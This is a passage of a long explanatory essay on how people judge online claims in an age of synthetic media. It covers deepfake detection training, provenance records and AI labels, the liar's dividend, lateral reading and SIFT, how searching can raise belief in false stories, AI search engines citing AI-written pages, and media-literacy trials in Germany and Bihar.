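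Before training, the analysts classified 72% of images correctly, about the same as the general public on similar images. Training raised their accuracy by 9 points. Most of the gain came from photographs, where accuracy rose by 14 points. The 4-point rise on AI images was not statistically significant. Because there were so few analysts, the true gain on photographs could be anywhere from 1 to 28 points. Analysts also gave more specific reasons after training, such as "chair seats don't levitate, usually".

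The presentation may have avoided teaching distrust because it covered ordinary photographic flaws as well as AI ones. Its seven real photographs had faults such as compression marks and poor focus, which showed the analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is synthetic. Kamali and colleagues did not test whether the gains lasted.

Lessons about deepfakes have had mixed results. *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes* (Huang and Hu, 2025) found in a US experiment that tips on how to spot deepfakes improved detection. Accuracy was still high a week later in every group, so this does not show that the tips had a lasting effect. *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025) found that a brief lesson had no direct effect in an experiment with 1,361 participants in Switzerland.

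So people can learn to spot the flaws of particular generators, at least for a short time. But both detailed studies used images from 2024 or earlier, and a student who learned those flaws would have to keep learning new ones. Geissler and colleagues reply that many propagandists use cheap, older models, so the skill will remain useful for some time. That is reasonable, but it means the skill works best against fakes made with the least care.

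### Rini and Habgood-Coote on recordings

Fakes could do harm even if nobody believed them, by weakening the support that real recordings give to testimony. In "Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop" (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini argues that recordings provide this support in two ways. They can correct a false account, as the White House tapes corrected President Nixon's account of Watergate. They also give anyone who might have been recorded a reason to tell the truth.

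The second effect can be fragile. Suppose a politician would gain 10 points of support by lying about what she said at a meeting, but would instead lose 50 if a recording contradicted her. If there is a 30% chance that a convincing recording exists, lying would lose her 8 points on average, so she tells the truth. If people become half as likely to believe recordings, her chance of being caught falls to 15% and lying would gain her 1 point on average. Listeners can then no longer rely on her word, even though nobody has made a deepfake of the meeting.

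Joshua Habgood-Coote argues in "Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse" (2023) that trust in recordings has always rested on social practices. People have manipulated photographs since the nineteenth century. In the 1920s, the *New York Evening Graphic* printed composite pictures of scenes that no one had photographed. Readers could still learn from other newspapers' photographs because photographers and editors had norms against faking and could punish those who broke them. He therefore sees deepfakes as part of a wider social problem and thinks people have focused too much on technical solutions.

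He is right about recordings from established organisations. A broadcaster that airs a fake can lose its reputation, so viewers have a reason to trust its footage that does not depend on how it looks. But recordings have also let people without a reputation contradict those who have one. In May 2020, Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident. Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old bystander, had filmed an officer kneeling on his neck. If video became easy to dismiss, someone like her would lose more than a broadcaster would. She would depend more on other witnesses and cameras, and in this case there were several.

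### Dismissing real recordings as fake

In 2019, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get when public awareness of deepfakes makes it easier to dismiss a real recording as fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had attended and many had taken their own pictures, so reporters could easily show that he was wrong. It would be much harder to prove that a recording of a private conversation was real.

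Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) ran the main experiments on whether this tactic works. In five studies, more than 15,000 Americans saw reports of real politicians' scandals, and some also saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial raised support for the politician when the report was in writing, but mostly made no difference when there was a video. The researchers collected their data before convincing video generators were widely available, so video may now offer less protection against this tactic.

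Warnings can produce some of the same doubt. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos but did not help them identify fake ones. In an earlier British experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020), a deepfake of Barack Obama left more viewers uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media.

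The voice study by Müller and Choong may show growing distrust. In a 2021 version of their game, listeners recognised 72.9% of fake clips and 72.7% of real ones. By 2026, listeners recognised 71.2% of fakes but only 64.1% of real clips. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more sceptical without getting worse at detecting fakes.

Greater suspicion explains only part of the fall in accuracy on real speech. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes, but they did not. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for headlines, listeners who had become worse at telling real speech from fake, but no more suspicious, would have scored about 68% on both. That accounts for about 5 points of the 8.6-point fall, leaving 3 to 4 for extra suspicion. The comparison is also imperfect because players chose to take part and some of the real clips came from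 newer collections.

### Provenance records and AI labels

If looking is unreliable, a file could carry a record of where it came from. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program that follows the standard records how it made or changed the file, calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, and signs the record with a secret key. A viewer's software can then recalculate the fingerprint and check the signature. The check will fail if someone has altered the file without adding to the record.

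| | What its presence shows | What its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signed record | Whoever controls the key signed this record, and the file has not changed since | Very little, because most cameras do not sign files and many platforms remove the records |
| Watermark, such as Google's SynthID | A particular company's AI tools probably made or edited at least part of the item | Only that the detector found no such mark; another company's tool may have made the item |
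| Platform's AI label | The uploader declared that the item used AI, or the platform detected this | Very little, because uploaders can stay silent and detectors miss items |

A valid record is only reliable if the device that signed it is reliable. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign a picture it had not taken. Even a reliable record cannot show whether someone staged the scene or wrote a false caption.

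If signing became common, a missing camera record would be stronger evidence that a picture is synthetic. Suppose that 5% of photographs have a valid record and no synthetic pictures do. The absence of a record then multiplies the odds that a picture is synthetic by only about 1.05. If 90% of photographs had a record, its absence would multiply the odds by 10. This would help viewers, but honest people whose phones are too old to sign photographs would come under suspicion.

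People often have no chance to notice these records. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look.

People who do see a record can misunderstand it. Kevin Feng and colleagues (2023) showed provenance information to 595 people in the United States and Britain in a simulated social media feed. The information made them trust deceptive images less, as intended. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, they also doubted honest content. Such a record may only mean that someone used a program that does not support the standard.

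AI labels have a similar problem, as they mostly produce general distrust of anything that used AI. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the same two countries. An "AI-generated" label made people less willing to believe a headline whether it was true or false, and even if a human had written it. Many assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

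Labelling some items can also make people trust unlabelled ones more than they should. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines led people to rate the other false headlines as more accurate. AI labels may similarly lead viewers to assume that an unlabelled video of a doctor is real footage.

Labels also don't reliably remove the influence of what people have seen. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) told some readers that an AI model had written a message about public policy. Most believed the label, but the message persuaded them about as much as it persuaded readers who saw no label. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) found that people kept relying on a deepfake confession even after a warning that it was fake.

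### Synthetic does not mean false

Whether an item is synthetic sometimes settles whether its claim is true. If nobody called Dr Gómez exists, Dr Gómez's claim to be a doctor is false. In other cases, it settles only whether the item is good evidence. A synthetic video posted as proof that a bridge has collapsed doesn't prove it, though the bridge may still have collapsed.

Whether his claim about fruit is true is a separate question. If whoever runs the account had hired an actor and filmed him with a C2PA camera, the record would be valid, but fruit still would not starve a tumour. A hospital could also use an AI presenter to read accurate advice written by its doctors. A viewer who rejected only synthetic videos would believe the actor's false claim and miss the hospital's accurate advice.

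Knowing that an item is synthetic can still help a viewer judge its claims. Suppose that 60% of the AI-made health videos in the woman's feed make false claims, compared with 20% of the filmed ones. She should be warier of the AI-made videos, but if she dismissed them all as false, she would be wrong about 40% of them. The difference would shrink if more hospitals and charities started using AI presenters. She has to look beyond the video to find out whether fruit can starve a tumour.

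## Corroboration: checking a source against other sources

To find out whether fruit can starve a tumour, the woman needs to see what other sources say about the claim and whoever made it. The pessimist's fourth premise is that synthetic content has contaminated the pages people use for this checking. That is a much smaller problem for people who start from a source they already know to be reliable than for people who type a claim into a search box and believe what comes up.

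### Leaving the page

The website minimumwage.com shows how checking can work. In 2014 it published an article arguing that if the United States raised wages to Danish levels, food would cost more and there would be fewer jobs. The site looked professional and linked to *The New York Times*. Its "About" page named its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, which described itself as a non-profit research organisation. But Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels, had created both the site and the institute, and neither website mentioned this.

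Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, describe how a professional fact-checker investigated the site.

1. She glanced at the article for six seconds, then opened the "About" page and found the institute's name.
2. She opened the institute's website in a new tab and read its description of itself, which she called "profoundly not helpful".
3. After about half a minute, she searched for the institute's name in another tab. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations, which described the institute as one of several front groups set up by a PR firm.
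4. The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the text for the institute's name to confirm the quotation.

This took a little over two minutes, and she had barely read the article. The method is called lateral reading because the new tabs open sideways across the browser.

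Wineburg and McGrew gave the same task to 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. All the fact-checkers traced the site to Berman, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six historians and ten students also did, but took about twice as long. Four-fifths of the students did not look into who was behind the site in the first five minutes.

In another task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians had perhaps 200 to 500, and had split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, but half of the historians would not choose between them and 15 of the students preferred the College. Seven historians commented on the references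 that made the College's article look scholarly, which were listed at the bottom.

Leaving the page helps only if the search finds someone else's view. One historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com by typing "minimum wage.com" into Google, and every result on the page came from the organisation itself. The fact-checkers spent longer reading through the results before clicking, which Wineburg and McGrew called click restraint. When the task was to find out who had funded a lawsuit, this made them slightly slower than the students, but they relied on better sources.

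The study had only ten fact-checkers, so the exact times mean little, and two of the historians worked in much the same way as the fact-checkers. The tasks also favoured lateral reading, because two of the websites looked far more neutral than they were. Someone who stayed on an honest website would have been misled less. The study shows what skilled people do, but not whether a course can teach everybody else the same habit.

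### Checklists and SIFT

For years, teachers had instead recommended judging websites against a checklist. Mike Caulfield, an American digital-literacy educator, traces this advice to librarians in *A Short History of CRAAP* (2018), a post on his blog, Hapgood. Librarians had long used criteria such as accuracy, authority and currency to choose material for their collections, and when the web arrived they taught students to apply the same criteria to websites. The best-known checklist is the CRAAP test, which stands for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Research in the 1990s had already found that checklists did not work well as a teaching tool.

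An article in the education magazine Kappan lists typical questions for judging a website, such as whether the page has spelling errors and whether it loads quickly. Minimumwage.com would have done well on most of them. Such features are easy to fake. Questions about authority and purpose are better, but a student who answers them from the "About" page is relying on the site's own description of itself.

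Caulfield's *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (2019) sets out an alternative, a routine of four moves called SIFT. The woman could apply them to the fruit video like this.

- **Stop.** She notices that she has never heard of Dr Gómez, and decides not to believe or share the video yet.
- **Investigate the source.** She looks for him in a medical register.
- **Find better coverage.** She forgets about Dr Gómez and reads what a large cancer charity says about diet and tumours.
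- **Trace claims, quotes and media to their original context.** If the video mentions a study, she finds it and sees whether the researchers tested patients or only cells in a dish.

A reader doesn't have to make all four SIFT moves every time. If a foundation for saving koalas announces that koalas are extinct, Caulfield suggests it may be best to ignore the foundation and look for the best source on koalas. He also thinks a minute is often enough to learn who is behind a page. In *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym*, he describes lateral reading as a principle behind at least two of the moves. The project page *SIFT* says hundreds of research libraries in North America now teach the routine.

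Finding better coverage can mean scanning several sources to see what most of them say. Synthetic content could do the most damage at this step, because a reader can easily count one source several times.

### When three reports count as one

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. She then finds a report from a source that is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The report triples the odds to 3 to 4. Each further report triples them again if its author did not rely on the earlier ones.

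| What she finds | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Three independent reports | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| One report and two copies of it | 3 to 4 | 43% |

Reports copied from one source add no more evidence than a guru's followers do when they repeat his views. Respectable outlets also copy, and several newspapers besides *The Sun* printed the false allegations about Liverpool supporters at Hillsborough. In 2012, an independent panel traced the allegations to a Sheffield news agency, which had got them from police officers and a local member of parliament. A reader who compared the newspapers would have found that they agreed, because their reports came from the same agency.

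The fact-checker's work on minimumwage.com has a milder version of the same weakness. SourceWatch and National Public Radio both passed on what one *New York Times* reporter had seen. The fact-checker followed the citation and learned that the quotation was genuine, but she still had only the reporter's account of the missing office.

Readers usually don't know whether reports are independent, and even a little doubt makes matching reports much weaker evidence. Suppose each source would publish the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, which gives the same ratio of three. If the reader sees a one-in-ten chance that the second and third reports are copies, finding all three should raise her estimate to 70% instead of 87%. If she thinks the chance is one in two, her estimate should reach only 50%, not much more than after a single report. Even a small chance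 of copying matters because three independent sources would all publish the same false claim less than 1% of the time, while one source with two copiers would do so 20% of the time.

AI makes copying harder to detect. If a website copies an article word for word, a reader can find the original by searching for a sentence in quotation marks. But an AI model can rewrite the article in seconds with a new headline, a different order and an invented author. The two pages may then have no sentence in common, even though one was copied from the other. This also makes it hard to measure how often such copying happens.

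Pages rewritten from the same source tend to keep its mistakes, even when their wording differs. The *New Oxford American Dictionary* once included an invented word, "esquivalience", to catch anyone who copied it, since another dictionary was unlikely to invent the same word. Similarly, if four health pages give the same wrong date for a study, they probably have a common origin. But readers can't spot the error unless they know the right date, so tracing the claim back to the study is usually more practical. Two pages can also share a mistake without either copying the other, if the same AI model wrote both.

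### What happened when people searched

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested the most obvious way of checking a story, which is to search for it. In five studies between 2019 and 2021, they showed Americans popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication. Participants said whether each article's main claim was true, with or without instructions to look for evidence online. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles.

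In the first study, searching made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading story as true. This was a 19% increase, which implies a rise from about 30% to 36%. The other four studies also found an increase.

| Study | Comparison | False or misleading stories | True stories from low-quality outlets | True stories from mainstream outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who searched and people who did not | +5.7 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
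| 2 | The same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +8.1 | −2.4 (not statistically significant) |
| 3 | As in study 2, but three to five months after publication | +6.6 | +11.5 | No clear change |
| 4 | As in study 2, with stories about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +8.5 | No clear change |
| 5 | As in study 1, with a record of people's Google results | +10.7 | +23 | +9.1 |

*Change in the percentage of stories rated true, in percentage points.*

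In the second study, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a story false or misleading switched to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed a story switched the other way.

In the two studies with a separate group who did not search, searching raised belief in true stories slightly more than belief in false ones, by 7.2 points against 5.7 in the first study and 15 against 10.7 in the fifth. Searchers became more willing to believe stories in general rather than more distrustful, so these two studies don't show that searching simply made people worse judges. Discernment shrank in the other three studies, but they had no group who judged a story twice without searching, so some of the change may have come from people reconsidering their first answer.

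The effect of searching seems to depend heavily on the quality of the results. A data void is a search topic on which few reliable pages exist, so poor ones fill the results. A false story can easily create one, because reliable outlets may ignore it and fact-checkers may never get to it, while low-quality outlets copy it from each other. In the fifth study, 38% of people who searched about a false story saw at least one unreliable news site in their top ten results, compared with 15% for true stories. Searching increased belief in false stories among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites. It made no difference among those who saw only very reliable sites, so even good results did not help people reject false stories.

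People's choice of search terms affected what they found. When they pasted in a false story's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of those results were the original article, but when Aslett and colleagues excluded it, the figures were still 57% and 18%. One headline warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while those that used "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so searching for it mostly returned pages by people who believed the claim.

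However, only about 9% of searches used a headline or web address. Judging from the figures, these made up roughly a quarter of the searches that returned unreliable results, so telling people not to paste headlines would solve only part of the problem. People who got unreliable results may also have differed from the others in other ways. For example, people with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste the headline.

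Aslett and colleagues chose the articles, whereas people at home decide for themselves what to check. The researchers also told participants who could find no evidence from a trusted source to use the most relevant evidence they could find, even from a source they distrusted, which is far from lateral reading. But a further experiment with different instructions found similar effects, so this wording probably doesn't fully explain the result. The fact-checkers often disagreed about the articles, and the effect was weaker for stories that they most agreed were false. It might be weaker still for something as plainly wrong as the fruit cure.

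A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, had the opposite result. Its 104 participants watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them, and their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had doubted the videos from the start, and plenty of reliable material about COVID-19 was available by then. Searching probably helps when reliable sources have covered a claim in the same words that people use to search for it.

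### What AI answers cite

All of these searches took place before AI answers became common. A generative search engine generates an answer to a query and cites web pages, so it selects the sources that a careful reader would once have picked from a list. If those sources are synthetic, the contamination premise gains some support.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classed about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

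The 16% figure is more likely to be too low than too high, given Pangram's errors. Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts as AI-written. Its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 1.5%, but that would account for only about one percentage point of the 16. It recognised all 200 texts that the researchers generated for the test, but missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the real figure would be about 23%. This estimate is rough because people may have written some of the 105 articles, and health or government pages may be easier or harder to classify than news.

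AI-generated text, like AI-generated video, is not necessarily false. Some of the pages that Pangram flagged were in a US government archive of medical research, where a scientist may have used AI to write up a real trial. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test whether the flagged pages were accurate, but they checked 200 of them for disclosures of AI use and found none.

The flagged pages came from 1,754 websites, few of them among the most popular. The 25 most-cited websites, which included Wikipedia and several government sites, received 24% of all citations but accounted for only 3% of the AI-generated pages. More than half of the flagged pages were on websites where Pangram flagged only one or two pages. A reader who sticks to citations from organisations she recognises will therefore probably avoid much of this material, but she may also miss a good specialist site she has never heard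 of.

A list of citations can make an answer look better supported than it is. Answers with citations had nine on average, but if all nine pages repeat the same press release, they amount to one source. A linked page may also fail to support the sentence it accompanies, according to *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026). *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions that the displayed citations are not a complete record of what the system retrieved, so a reader cannot fully trace where an answer came from.

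Asking an AI system the same question twice does not provide a second opinion, because both answers may contain the same mistake. A changed answer is still a useful warning. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five generative systems. On questions with answers of yes, no or mixed, up to 28% of a system's answers changed within a day. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI Overview answered no, then answered yes five minutes later.

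Readers can see that sources disagree by looking down a list of ordinary search results. Kirsten and colleagues found that all ten results pointed to the same answer for only 16% of these questions. A generative system usually settles on one answer, so readers have to open the links to find the disagreement.

### Whether people open the links

Few people open the sources cited in AI summaries. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* describes nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. When an AI summary appeared, people clicked on one of its sources about 1% of the time. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one. According to Pew Research Center, 58% of the participants saw at least one summary that month.

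These figures don't show that people are careless, because someone who asks for the capital of Australia doesn't need to check the answer. The summaries may also appear mostly for questions that a short answer can settle. But people also did little checking in a user study of several chatbots. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's users interacted with references the most, yet they clicked on only about 12% and hovered over about 22%. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

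Citations can increase trust even when nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated chatbot answers as more trustworthy with one citation than with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than valid ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because of what they found or because they were already suspicious.

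A citation that nobody has opened is therefore just part of how the page looks, like the references that impressed the historians. It corroborates the claim only when someone finds that the cited page supports it and did not get it from the same source as the page citing it.

### Where to start a check

The contamination premise applies most strongly to people who search for a claim using its own wording. Whoever invented the claim chose that wording and can fill the search results with more pages that repeat it. Aslett and colleagues found this problem before generative AI was widely available, but AI makes the extra pages cheaper to produce. Searching for a person's name has a similar weakness. If the woman types "Dr Alejandro Gómez" into Google, she may find an AI-written biography, an interview and some grateful patients, all created by whoever runs the account.

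A reader would do better to check sources that a fraudster can't easily change. A fraudster can publish a thousand pages about a doctor but would find it much harder to add that doctor to a medical register, or to change what a national cancer charity says about diet. This way of checking still works when most of the web is unreliable, but the reader must already trust the register or the charity, as the first premise requires.

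She can learn something even if the charity's website never mentions the four fruits. Suppose the website would leave them out 5% of the time if they really starved tumours, because such a treatment would be important news, and 70% of the time if they didn't. Their absence then divides the odds that the fruits work by 14. If she had put the chance at 20%, it should fall to less than 2%. By contrast, a national newspaper's silence about a warehouse fire in a small town is almost no evidence against the fire, since the paper probably wouldn't cover it anyway.

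Search engines still help people find such sources. She could search for "diet and cancer treatment" instead of the video's own phrases, then look through the results for an organisation she knows before clicking. If she prefers to ask a chatbot, she can use its answer as a list of places to look and open the page from the source she trusts most.

Corroboration works best for claims that established institutions have a reason to cover, such as those about medical treatments and national politics. It is less useful for a rumour about a local school or a story that broke an hour ago, because reliable sources may not have covered it yet and a search will mostly find people repeating each other. In those cases, the most useful of Caulfield's moves may be the first, "stop", because a reader can often wait before deciding what to believe.

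## Taught skill: what media-literacy lessons achieve

Professional fact-checkers can judge an unfamiliar website in minutes, but most people would need lessons to learn how. The pessimist's claim that lessons are too weak to do this (the first half of the fifth premise) is true of most short ones, which have small effects that often fade within weeks. However, a course of four classes in India improved teenagers' judgement for at least four months.

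### Four approaches and their average effects

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combines 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging sources, with 17,120 participants, and sorts the lessons into four approaches.

Suppose a class is reading a chemical company's report that the local river is clean. In a lesson on historical thinking, pupils would ask who wrote the report and in what circumstances, then compare it with other accounts, as a historian does with an old document. A lesson on sourcing would focus on the report's author, date and purpose. In a lesson on multiple document literacy, pupils would read several conflicting reports and work out what is happening to the river, keeping track of who claims what. In a lesson on lateral reading, they would leave the report almost immediately and look up the company.

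Fendt and colleagues measure the effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the distance between a typical score and the average. If untaught pupils average 50 points on a test and about two-thirds of them score between 40 and 60, the standard deviation is about 10 points. The average effect across all the studies was 0.42 standard deviations, which would add 4.2 points on this test. That would move a pupil from the middle of the untaught group to ahead of about 66% of it.

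| Approach | Studies | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral reading | 14 | 0.55 |
| Historical thinking | 7 | 0.42 |
| Sourcing | 23 | 0.41 |
| Multiple document literacy | 20 | 0.35 |

Lateral reading did best of the four approaches, but its lead over the other three is uncertain. If all four were equally good, a difference this large would still turn up about 9% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

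Results also varied widely within each approach. Fendt and colleagues expect the effect in a new study to fall between −0.33 and 1.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one in seven would be negative, meaning pupils who had the lesson would do worse than those who did not.

The lessons improved how people searched (average effect 0.51) and what they knew about sources (0.52) more than how accurately they judged a source's credibility (0.29). Pupils may find it easier to learn how to check a source than how to judge what they find. Some studies gave the lowest possible score to people who judged a source correctly without using the method they had been taught, so a gain in one of those studies may show only that pupils followed instructions.

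Half of the lessons lasted 90 minutes or less. Courses with several sessions did slightly better than single lessons (effect sizes of 0.46 and 0.38), though the difference could be due to chance. An extra 100 minutes of lateral reading was associated with an effect about 0.10 larger, while extra time on sourcing was associated with a smaller effect. These comparisons are between separate studies, so the longer courses may also have had different pupils or harder tests.

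The review gives little idea of how long the effects last. Fendt and colleagues name only three studies that tested people again after a delay, so the average effect of 0.42 mostly describes what people could do soon after a lesson.

The quality of the studies is another reason for caution. In 36 of the 64, researchers did not randomly assign individuals to a lesson, often because they had to assign whole classes. When Fendt and colleagues asked the original researchers for their data, fewer than 20% replied, and some of those had lost it.

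They conclude that publication bias (the tendency for unsuccessful results to go unpublished) is unlikely to be a serious problem, and one correction for it lowers the average effect only to 0.36. But in another of their checks, about 51% of the results were statistically significant when, judging by their pattern, only about 16% would have been if researchers had reported everything they tested. A gap like this is usually a sign of selective reporting, so the true average could be lower than 0.36.

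### Brief lessons in Germany and elsewhere

A German trial, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, is a better test of what a short lesson can do. The trial randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults to groups and tested them again two weeks later. One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones. Another learned to search for evidence about a particular claim, and a control group had neither lesson.

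Both lessons improved discernment slightly, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The lateral reading lesson lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while the search lesson raised trust in trustworthy ones. People in both groups also seemed to search for more information. Aslett and colleagues had found that searching could make people more likely to believe false stories, so it is reassuring that the search lesson did not backfire.

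Two weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect any advantage from the lessons. Discernment had improved in every group, including the control group, so this doesn't necessarily mean that people had forgotten what they learned. Suppose the control group's score rises from 60 to 66 while the score of a group that had a lesson rises from 63 to 66. The control group has caught up without the other group getting worse. Taking the first test may have given everyone useful practice, or the second test may have been easier.

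Making a lesson simpler does not seem to make its benefit last, judging by the short-lived effect of the rule of thumb in *Rhyme or reason*. The paper notes that earlier lessons gave people between three and ten instructions to remember. Some were as demanding as checking whether a story's consequences follow logically from its causes, which few people will do while scrolling. The researchers instead taught people in the Netherlands a rhyme, "Voelt het raar? Dan is het niet waar!" ("Does it feel odd? That means it is not true!"). They also told people that everyone sometimes falls for fake news and that they were capable of recognising it.

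The rhyme would be a poor guide even if people remembered it for years, because a claim can feel odd and still be true. Doctors once found the true cause of stomach ulcers odd, while a calm man in a white coat recommending fruit may not seem odd even if his advice is wrong.

The effects of some short lessons may last longer. In *Building resilience*, a Belgian experiment, brief news-literacy messages still had an effect after two weeks. But the participants were evaluating a false news article, so the effect may have been general distrust rather than better judgement.

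### Four classes in Bihar

The most encouraging evidence comes from Bihar, India's poorest state. For *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) recruited 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages, nearly as many participants as in all 64 earlier studies combined. Students in about half of the villages, chosen at random, took a course on health misinformation, while students in the other villages took a course in conversational English.

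The misinformation course had four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, held after school in community libraries, with homework in between. The first class covered what misinformation is and what harm it can do, and the second covered people's own biases and those of the media. In the third, students learned to judge sources, verify claims and decide what to share, using tools such as reverse image search and WhatsApp's label for messages forwarded many times. In the last class, they role-played disagreements with relatives. One student played a parent who repeats a false health claim at dinner, and another played the child who has to respond.

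Teachers taught students to look for the right authority on each subject, such as a government community health worker on illness, and not to believe someone just because that person belongs to their ethnic group. The teachers did not recommend particular newspapers or channels, partly because Indian news media have become less credible.

In the weeks after the last class, students rated four true and four false health stories. The classes had covered only two of these stories. About four months after the course, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the students and one parent or guardian of each.

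| What the researchers tested | Effect soon after the course | Effect four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Telling true health stories from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Telling true political stories from false ones | Not tested | 0.31 |
| Trusting reliable sources more than unreliable ones | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Parents telling true health stories from false ones | Not tested | 0.27 |

*Differences between the misinformation course and the English course, in standard deviations.*

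These figures include students who missed classes. The average student attended about three of the four, so the effect was probably larger for those who attended all four. Amar and colleagues estimate that the course moved a typical student from the middle of the untaught group to ahead of 61% of it.

Belief in all four false health stories fell, most for the claim that cow urine cures COVID-19. Belief in the true stories also fell slightly at first, but after four months there was no clear difference. Nearly everyone already believed the true stories, such as one saying that smoking causes lung cancer, so they were a poor test of whether students had become more suspicious, and the apparent improvement in discernment is uncertain.

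The results on political stories are better evidence that students had learned more than suspicion. India held a general election between the two surveys, and the researchers tested students on stories that had spread during the campaign. The classes had avoided politics because the state government was a partner in the course. Students who had taken the course were less likely to believe the false political stories and no less likely to believe the true ones. They had apparently learned something about judging claims that they could apply to a new subject.

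The students made less progress in judging sources. The survey asked how far they trusted reliable sources, such as qualified doctors and government health notices, and unreliable ones, such as rumours and unqualified practitioners. After four months, the effect had halved. The students still distrusted the unreliable sources more than the untaught group did, but their trust in the reliable ones was, if anything, slightly lower. The questions were about familiar kinds of source, so they do not show how well a student could investigate an unfamiliar website.

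Students who took the course became better at judging stories, but they did no better than other students on questions about concepts such as confirmation bias. A school that tested them only on definitions would have concluded that the course had failed.

The course changed judgement more than behaviour. Students reported checking facts more often, but the course had no overall effect on two choices the researchers offered them. One was whether to enter a lottery for a subscription to a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and the other was whether to become "truth ambassadors" who would help to dispel misinformation in a crisis. Only boys became more willing to act against misinformation, though boys and girls had improved equally at judging stories. Amar and colleagues think that local expectations about girls make it harder for them to confront people in public.

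The parents improved nearly as much as the students. Students had taken home printed summaries and done homework that involved family discussions, so some parents may have learned how to judge health claims. But they may only have heard from their children that particular claims were false. That would fit with the lack of clear effects on the parents' other answers.

### Why the Indian course did better

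The German and Indian trials differed in too many ways for a comparison to explain their results. But in Bihar, the students who took media-literacy classes and those who took English classes all went to village libraries with their classmates, had four classes over the same months and expected a government certificate at the end. None of these things can explain on its own why the media-literacy group became better at judging stories than the English group.

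The difference must come from what the teachers taught or from the teachers themselves, and the trial cannot separate the two. An Indian media-literacy organisation selected the 50 misinformation teachers, including journalists, professors and fact-checkers, from 400 applicants. The researchers recruited the English teachers separately. If the misinformation teachers were more engaging, they may account for some of the effect.

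Badrinathan told the magazine Stanford Social Innovation Review that the study's most important lesson was the value of official backing, which made parents want to send their children and students take the classes seriously. She may well be right, but the trial did not test this, because the English course had the same backing. To test it, researchers would have to run the misinformation course both with and without government backing.

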